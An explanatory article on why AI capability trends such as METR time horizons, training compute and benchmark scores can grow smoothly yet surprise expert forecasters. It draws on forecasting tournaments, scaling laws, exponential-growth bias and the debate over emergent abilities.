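# Why AI progress can be smooth on trend lines yet surprise expert forecasters

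## What smooth progress and forecaster surprise mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved along fairly regular curves by several measures, yet experts who forecast its progress have often expected less than they got. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to forecast the "80% time horizon" at the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes with 80% reliability. It had been rising at a fairly steady rate for years. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos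 Preview. The forecast was not yet wrong, but most of the growth that the median expert expected had already happened, with more than seven months of the year left.

In 2012, a neural network startled specialists by winning the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016, the program AlphaGo startled them again by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. People have argued ever since about whether specialists could have expected these results from a good graph of earlier progress.

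### Benchmarks, trend lines and doubling times

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. METR's benchmark has more than a hundred software tasks, and FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has very hard mathematics problems. When the best systems score near the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. METR ran into this problem with Mythos Preview. On the day it added the model to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

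A trend line is a curve that someone fits to past measurements and extends forward to make a forecast. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR tried a straight line, a hyperbola (which shoots up to infinity at a finite date) and an exponential, and the exponential fitted much the best. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so one number describes its pace: the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and d the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

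H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In the LEAP forecast, for example, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours, the record when the survey opened, to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That is growth by a factor of about 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which makes the doubling time about seven months.

Exponential growth is easiest to see on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from one hour to two is as long as the step from ten to twenty, whereas on an ordinary axis it is as long as the step from ten to eleven. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives log H = log H₀ + (t/d) log 2, a straight line whose slope depends only on the doubling time.

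People who know this can still forget to use it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, went back over his own forecasts, some of them made as a member of the LEAP panel. One of the mistakes he found was that he had not fully appreciated how steady progress looks on a log curve, where a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who watches a score creep up by two points, and pencils in two more for next year, is due for a shock although the line never bends. (The rule works only for low scores, since no score can double past 100%.)

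### Smooth in what measure, on what scale, over what period

To call progress smooth is to leave three things unstated, and changing any of them can change the verdict.

One reason AI progress can be both smooth and surprising is that a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its performance on a particular task. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare a language model's loss, roughly how badly it predicts text, with its accuracy at particular tasks. As developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), loss falls along a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. Accuracy can rise more abruptly. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right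 less than 1% of the time, but the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the version with 175 billion got 80% right. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average, because any one task is a tiny slice of what a model can produce and can change fast while the whole changes slowly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that other metrics might make such abilities predictable further in advance.

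Mythos Preview is a newer case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* placed the model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks. The jump on that index translates to 2.86 doublings of the 50%-reliability time horizon in two months, which would raise it from about 12 hours to 87. METR's tasks could neither confirm nor refute that figure because it is far above their 16-hour limit.

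The choice of axis scale affects how smooth progress looks, even when the measure stays the same. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 50% horizons of two successive Anthropic models: about 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. On a linear axis, that increase is larger than all previous AI progress combined, while on a logarithmic axis it is 1.2 doublings in a series that already contained many. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) uses the same two models to argue that the steep horizon graph and the nearly straight ECI graph are the same graph with the vertical axis transformed, and that neither axis measures capability itself. If Lewis is right, a graph can show that a stated quantity grew smoothly, but the claim that AI "really" progressed smoothly has no clear meaning yet.

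A forecast based on a trend also depends on the period used to measure that trend. In January 2026, when the 50% horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what it would be at the end of the year. A month later, Cotra calculated what different periods of the record would have implied.

| Measurements used | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
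| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | about 16 hours |
| From 2024 onwards | 118 days | about 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | about 54 hours |

All three lines are smooth, and the highest forecast is more than three times the lowest. Trends based on recent data are also less reliable because they cover short periods. For example, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days when the year was only two-thirds over. The choice of period seems to matter more than the details of measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. The faster line has held up so far. METR's November 2026 update, *AI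 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The LEAP forecast implies a doubling time of seven months, almost exactly the 2019–2025 figure, and METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability. The median expert may well have followed the longer, slower version of the trend.

### Two meanings of surprise

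In one sense, an outcome is surprising to the extent that the forecaster gave it a low probability, which can be checked years later if the forecast was written down. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on world events. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%.

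Giving a low probability to an event that then happens doesn't prove the forecaster made a mistake, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Judging a forecaster requires scoring many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

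A forecaster can score well overall and still be very surprised by AI progress. For the Olympiad gold, a forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Both scores are very poor. If each forecaster also gave that same probability to nine other events that didn't happen, those forecasts would add almost no error, and the averages would fall to 0.096 and 0.090. Both forecasters would then look good, with almost the same score, even though one thought the gold nearly four times as likely. Something like this happened in the tournament. Over the 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. But on four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average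 probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

The second sense of surprise is the number of years between the forecast date and the actual date. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which Todd counts as more than three years early. The gap was much larger for famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve one was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

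The size of a forecaster's error doesn't determine how unlikely they thought the outcome was. A researcher who answered 2054 with a very wide spread of dates might still have put a tenth of the probability on the next few years, and so was 28 years off but only moderately surprised. In a fast-growing series that doubles every three and a half months, a forecast of half the true value is only three and a half months behind, but a confident forecaster may have given the true value almost no chance.

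### Whose surprise

"Experts were surprised" usually means that the median forecast was too low. The median is the middle forecast, with half the group above it, so some members may have done much better. Most LEAP panellists expected an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026, while Todd predicted 6, with a range of roughly 5 to 9. The spring result was higher than the middle of the panel expected but consistent with Todd's forecast.

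Cotra is one individual forecaster who was surprised. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 appeared in February, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to the January median, but METR was by then using new and harder tasks, so it is unclear how surprised Cotra should have been.

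The general public is a third case. One way to gauge its expectations is to ask people directly, as LEAP does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median year for the first model to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability was 2037, against 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The excitement that greets a result is much weaker evidence. The Olympiad gold caused plenty of excitement, yet Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and that the sixth, which they failed, was far beyond anything a system had managed. The medal was a large surprise relative to forecasters' 2022 predictions, but little surprise to someone who had followed the benchmarks until the month before.

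### Why a smooth line can surprise

Progress is smooth when its measurements follow a steady trend, but it can still surprise a forecaster who expected something else. Even a perfectly straight trend line will surprise people who never looked at it, or who looked and expected it to bend. Todd had looked and expected a bend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or fall back to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between, and progress stayed on the faster trend. Smooth progress can also be slower than expected. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. Progress turned out somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

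There are five possible explanations for such cases, and more than one may apply. Forecasters may have neglected trends they could have looked up. They may have read the trends on a scale that makes steady growth look negligible at first and then sudden. They may have judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for a person. Analysts may have picked the smooth trend line afterwards from many possible ones, so forecasters didn't have it to follow at the time. Or commentators may have overestimated how often forecasters were surprised, because they remembered the forecasts that were too low and forgot those that were accurate or too high.

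## The view that forecasters ignored a visible trend

The simplest explanation is that forecasters had the information they needed and didn't use it. AI systems improved largely because developers trained them with ever more computing power. That power grew at a fairly steady rate, and anyone who had plotted it would have expected large gains. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods able to use more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

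He attributes this to the exponential fall in the price of computation. Most researchers have worked as if the amount available to them would stay the same. Over the few years of a research project that is nearly true, and hand-built knowledge improves results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and simpler methods do better. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy. Go programs followed the same pattern twenty years later. Speech recognition had followed it earlier, in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, where statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

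If Sutton is right, specialists were badly placed to see the trend, because their methods looked best while computation was scarce. But he chose his examples in hindsight and gave no dates for his lesson. Someone who accepted it in 1997 would have known what kind of program would win at Go, but without growth rates could not have predicted that it would take until 2016.

### The inputs and how fast they grow

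Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is the product of two other quantities:

training compute = spending on the training run × operations per dollar.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar's worth of AI chips provides has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The periods differ, but the figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the 5-fold growth in compute. In logarithmic terms, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending and a quarter from better hardware. The hardware gains were uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubling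 as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

Another input is algorithmic efficiency, the performance that developers get out of a given number of operations. A method that reaches the same result with half the operations is equivalent to a doubling of compute, so the growth factors multiply. For example, if efficiency doubled in a year while compute grew 5-fold, the combined effect would be that of a 10-fold growth in compute. Plotting compute alone therefore understates the total, but people usually do it because compute is much easier to count. OpenAI's analysis *AI and compute* (2018) relied on compute for this reason and described algorithmic innovation and data as difficult to track.

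OpenAI's researchers estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, whereas doubling every two years would have produced only 7-fold growth over the same period. The researchers estimated each system's training compute in one of two ways. They counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes, or they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. The two methods differed by less than 10% for AlexNet.

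In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959. Before 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles every two years. The "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, hardly show up in the series. This is good evidence that people neglected the trend, since opinion about AI rose and fell while the main input kept growing.

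In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled a much larger set of 123 milestone systems. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. They also found what looked like a separate series of very large models. It began with AlphaGo in late 2015, at about a hundred or more times the compute of the main trend, and doubled roughly every 10 months.

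Neither graph existed when AlexNet won in 2012 or when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Forecasters could have collected the available numbers from papers and estimated the rest, but OpenAI did not do this until 2018. Before then, the trend they could easily see was the falling price of hardware, which did not indicate that spending was about to rise sharply. The criticism that forecasters ignored a visible trend is fairer for later surprises.

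### From compute to performance

A compute trend is useful to a forecaster only if compute predicts performance. Researchers call the regularities that connect the two scaling laws. The straight line that Ganguli and colleagues describe for a language model's loss, on two logarithmic axes, is a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. Taking logarithms gives log L = α log C₀ − α log C, a straight line with slope −α. (Some versions add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove.)

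The exponent α is small. Suppose it is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. At the current growth of 5-fold a year, the loss would fall by about 8% a year. Now suppose that compute doubles every d months from a starting level at which the loss is L₁. After t months the loss is

L(t) = L₁ × 2^(−αt/d).

So if compute grows at a steady rate and the power law holds, the loss falls by the same percentage every year, and a forecaster needs only d and α to extend the line. Sevilla and colleagues cite work on the link between scale and capability from 2017 onwards, so forecasters could have taken this step too by the time of GPT-3. But a fall of 8% a year sounds negligible, and forecasters can't tell from the formula what a model with 8% less loss will be able to do.

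### Why people misjudge steady growth

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and quadruples every year. It doubles every six months, which is close to the growth in training compute since 2010. In the first year it gains 3. One forecaster sees that gain and predicts a gain of 3 every year. A more careful forecaster updates each year, predicting that the next gain will equal the most recent one.

| Year | Actual value | Forecast that adds 3 every year | Forecast that adds the latest gain |
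|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | – |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 28 |
| 4 | 256 | 13 | 112 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 | 448 |

After five years, the first forecaster expects 16, but the true value is 1,024. The second does better, but the true value is still about 2.3 times the forecast every year, however many years of data the forecaster has.

Psychologists have known for fifty years that people do something like this. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend growing series by intuition, with the series shown either as numbers or as graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the results with a model. When a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if it grew by αe^(βb). Someone who extended the series correctly would have α and β both equal to 1. For most subjects, β was about 0.20 for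 numbers and 0.04 for graphs, while α varied a good deal from person to person.

Timmers and Wagenaar describe an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Five years later it should reach 22,026. Under their model, a person with α = 1 and β = 0.20 would predict about 400, and a person with β = 0.04 about 180. Seeing a longer series doesn't seem to improve people's predictions (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*).

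Showing people a falling series instead of a rising one does help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Dutch students 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. The best quarter of the students gave correct answers, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. If so, people should find it easier to follow the falling price of a computation than the rising number of computations a dollar buys, although the two contain the same information.

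Wording also makes a large difference. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021) told 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease and asked how many it would have in 30 days. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day and the other that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The right answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Large majorities in both groups (83% and 91%) believed that most other participants had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias did not protect people from it.

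The bias also shows up where people have money at stake. In a survey used in Stango and Zinman's *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, consumers estimated the interest rate on a loan from its repayments. When the true rate was 50% a year, the typical answer was about 30 percentage points too low. Their *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between them.

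It is less clear how much of this applies to AI forecasters, because the Dutch and Swiss students had to answer by intuition, whereas a forecaster can use a spreadsheet. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. This suggests that people can easily correct the bias by plotting the logarithm and extending a straight line, as AI forecasters often do. The LEAP panel's forecast implied a doubling time of seven months, so the panel correctly expected exponential growth but got the rate wrong. Growth bias better explains why people who have never plotted the trend are surprised.

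### How far OpenAI's line would have misled

A forecaster who accepted the neglect argument in May 2018 would have extended OpenAI's graph, the best available, and greatly overestimated future compute. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to the same plot. The compute in the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend line would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a likely cost of between $200 million and $1.5 billion. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million.

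Extending the trend line further makes the error larger. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 2 × 10²³ operations in 2017. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10³¹ operations by July 2025, when xAI released its model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run at the time of the estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the trend line is too high by a factor of nearly 70,000.

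The trend line ended up too high partly because of where it started. In *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, a follow-up by Sevilla's team, a commenter pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero then doubled that, and no model passed it for almost four years. But a line starting 44 times lower, at the level of the largest model before AlphaGo Master, would still have ended up more than a thousand times too high.

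| Source | Systems and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years |
| OpenAI | largest runs, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | largest runs, 2018 to 2020 | more than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale models, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months |

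OpenAI's measurement was reasonable. Sevilla's team found a similar doubling time, 3.7 months, when they fitted a single trend to 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, which covers nearly the same period. But the uncertainty range was 2.8 to 6.2 months, and over three years that is the difference between growth of about 7,400-fold and 56-fold. OpenAI was also cautious about the future. Its analysis warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term. The growth then stopped almost at once, and later resumed at a slower rate.

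Sevilla's team prefer the explanation that OpenAI had mixed two trends, one for ordinary models and one for a few very expensive ones. They admit that they sorted systems into the two groups by intuition and justified the sorting with a statistical threshold afterwards. On their reading, both trends continued, which supports the view that progress is smooth. But this would not have helped anyone in 2018, when the second trend was too new to distinguish from the first.

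These revisions weaken the neglect argument without refuting it. Every estimate since 2012, apart from the three-year lull, is much faster than Moore's law, so a forecaster who used any of them would have expected rapid growth. But the record doesn't support the idea that forecasters had one obvious trend line to follow.

### Inputs and abilities

GPT-3 appeared during the years when compute fell far short of OpenAI's line. It used only about 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, but it could write passable prose and do some arithmetic, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. A forecaster watching the record for the largest training run would have seen almost no change. The growth was in language models, whose parameter counts began doubling every four to eight months at some point between 2016 and 2018, according to earlier work that Sevilla and colleagues cite. To know to watch those counts,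 a forecaster would have needed some idea of what large language models would be good for, and the compute graph could not show that.

The same gap appeared again in 2024. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in September of that year. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined scale. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of 5-fold a year to training compute since 2020, so a forecaster could not have told from that trend that progress was about to more than double in speed.

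Those who hold the neglect view can fairly answer that reasoning models also work by using more computation, only when answering instead of in training. But Todd took such inputs into account and still misjudged what they would produce. In March 2025 he argued that four drivers of progress, including computation at the time of answering and the software that lets models act as agents, would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing truly new insights.

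### Forecasters who expected bottlenecks

Some people studied the compute trend and predicted that it would end. Two months after OpenAI published its graph, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that training runs growing at that rate would soon become unaffordable. Sevilla and colleagues describe two later analyses that reached similar conclusions. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues argued that compute requirements were outgrowing improvements in hardware. In 2022, Lohn and Musser extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling time and judged it unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties. They thought a slowdown might already have begun.

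Forecasters had good reason to expect growth in training compute to slow, and it did. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Compute was doubling every 3.4 months, which is growth of about 11.5-fold a year. If that rate had continued from a starting cost of $5 million, with chips giving 50% more performance per dollar each year, the hardware for one run would have cost the entire world budget after about six years.

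The forecasters had correctly identified a limit on one rate of growth, which was easy to mistake for a limit on growth in general. Anyone who concluded that AI progress would stall was wrong. Growth in compute settled at 5-fold a year, and investors were willing to pay far more than seemed plausible in 2018. Spending on AI infrastructure is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, about as much as OpenAI's estimate for all the world's hardware.

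Researchers who closely track the current trend make similar arguments about it. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the leading laboratories have already been adding computing power faster than the world's supply of it for AI has grown, and they can't keep doing that once they hold most of the supply. Forecasters who expect slower growth after 2027 for these reasons may turn out to be wrong, but they haven't ignored the trend.

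## The view that progress was measured on a misleading scale

On this view, forecasters who extended past scores into the future chose the wrong units. AI systems improved steadily, but the usual scores barely moved for years and then rose sharply. This can happen because a score has a floor and a ceiling, a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, or people only take notice when a system passes some mark, such as beating a champion.

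### Scores that follow an S-curve

A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a score that climbs from one end to the other tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Forecasters can straighten this S-curve by converting the score p into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A score of 10% means one success for every nine failures, or odds of 0.111. If the log-odds rise by the same amount every year, the odds grow by the same factor every year.

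Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 10% in one year. The odds of a correct answer rise from 0.0526 to 0.111, a factor of 2.11. Four more years at that rate multiply the odds by 2.11⁴, or about 19.9, which gives odds of 2.21 and a score of 2.21/3.21, or 69%. A forecaster who instead adds five percentage points a year expects a score of 30% over the same period.

| Years after the first score | Adding 5 points a year | Constant growth in the odds |
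|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 51% |
| 5 | 30% | 69% |
| 6 | 35% | 82% |
| 7 | 40% | 91% |

In the right-hand column, the yearly gain grows from 5 points to 18 and then shrinks, although the odds grow at a constant rate. The doubling rule that Todd had not fully appreciated applies at the bottom of this curve, where odds and percentages are almost equal.

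Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25%. One such test is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to law. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on it, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. A score of 30% is only 7% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, although it looks like almost a third. A score of 60% is 47% of the way.

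Extending the log-odds helps most when scores are low, but low scores are also the least reliable. Suppose the benchmark in the example has 100 questions. If the first system had got one more right, its score would have been 6% and the forecast would have dropped from 69% to 51%. With one fewer right, the forecast would have risen to 85%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite earlier work that also found forecasting especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

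### Tests with no partial credit

Many problems take several steps, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If a problem has ten steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of solving a ten-step problem |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 70% to 80% adds 8 points to the test score. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25 points, though the gain in accuracy is half as large. The second improvement also halves the errors, which is why researchers often prefer error rates for systems that are already good, as they did in the ImageNet contest.

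The same arithmetic may help explain why time horizons grow exponentially. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps half the time when pⁿ = ½, so n is roughly 0.69/(1 − p). Halving the error rate per step, 1 − p, therefore roughly doubles the length of problem the system can manage. If the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, that length grows exponentially. This is a simplification, because real AI agents can notice and correct their mistakes.

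*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) connects this kind of scoring to scaling laws. A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The chance of getting one token right is therefore e^(−loss), and the chance of getting k tokens in a row right is about e^(−k × loss). The table below shows how the chance of getting a five-token answer right changes if every tenfold increase in model size halves the loss, a rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

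| Relative model size | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Expected number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls gradually from the start, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero until the model is a hundred times larger. Small tests exaggerate the effect. The smallest model gets about one problem in 3,000 right, so on a test of 100 problems it would almost certainly score zero and seem unable to do the task at all.

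### Thresholds

A threshold such as "beats the champion" hides even more, because it reduces a gradual rise to a single date. Chess and Go players have ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another. Elo is itself a log-odds scale, on which every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ignoring draws, a program that starts 400 points below the champion and gains 200 points a year would be expected to win about 9% of games against the champion at the start, 24% after one year and 50% after two.

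| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | +200 | 76% | 91% |
| 4 | +400 | 91% | 99.3% |

Within four years the champion goes from almost certain to win a match to almost certain to lose it. People who hear only about match results will think something dramatic happened in the middle. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, makes the same point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As the athlete trains, jump height rises gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

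Still, a forecaster could have estimated when the program would win by plotting its rating against the champion's, which is public. To forecast when a language model will learn to add or translate, a forecaster would likewise need to know how low the loss must fall first. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether anyone can know this in advance.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples from earlier work, including GPT-3's jump in arithmetic at a training compute of about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's model LaMDA made a similar jump at about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better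 than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

An apparently flat trend misled experts about Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, after training with about eight times as much compute.

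Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. They measured the loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. Progress was therefore occurring before the scores showed it, but they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. They also pointed out that many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit for intermediate steps can't be the whole explanation.

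Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the scoring explanation. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability appeared suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct them (the edit distance), the ability improved smoothly. With a larger set of problems, even the small models scored above chance on strict accuracy, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

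They also reanalysed published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei listed appeared under just two of the 39 scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. This figure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two methods. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

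In a final set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that scoring rules created every other jump. The researchers say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

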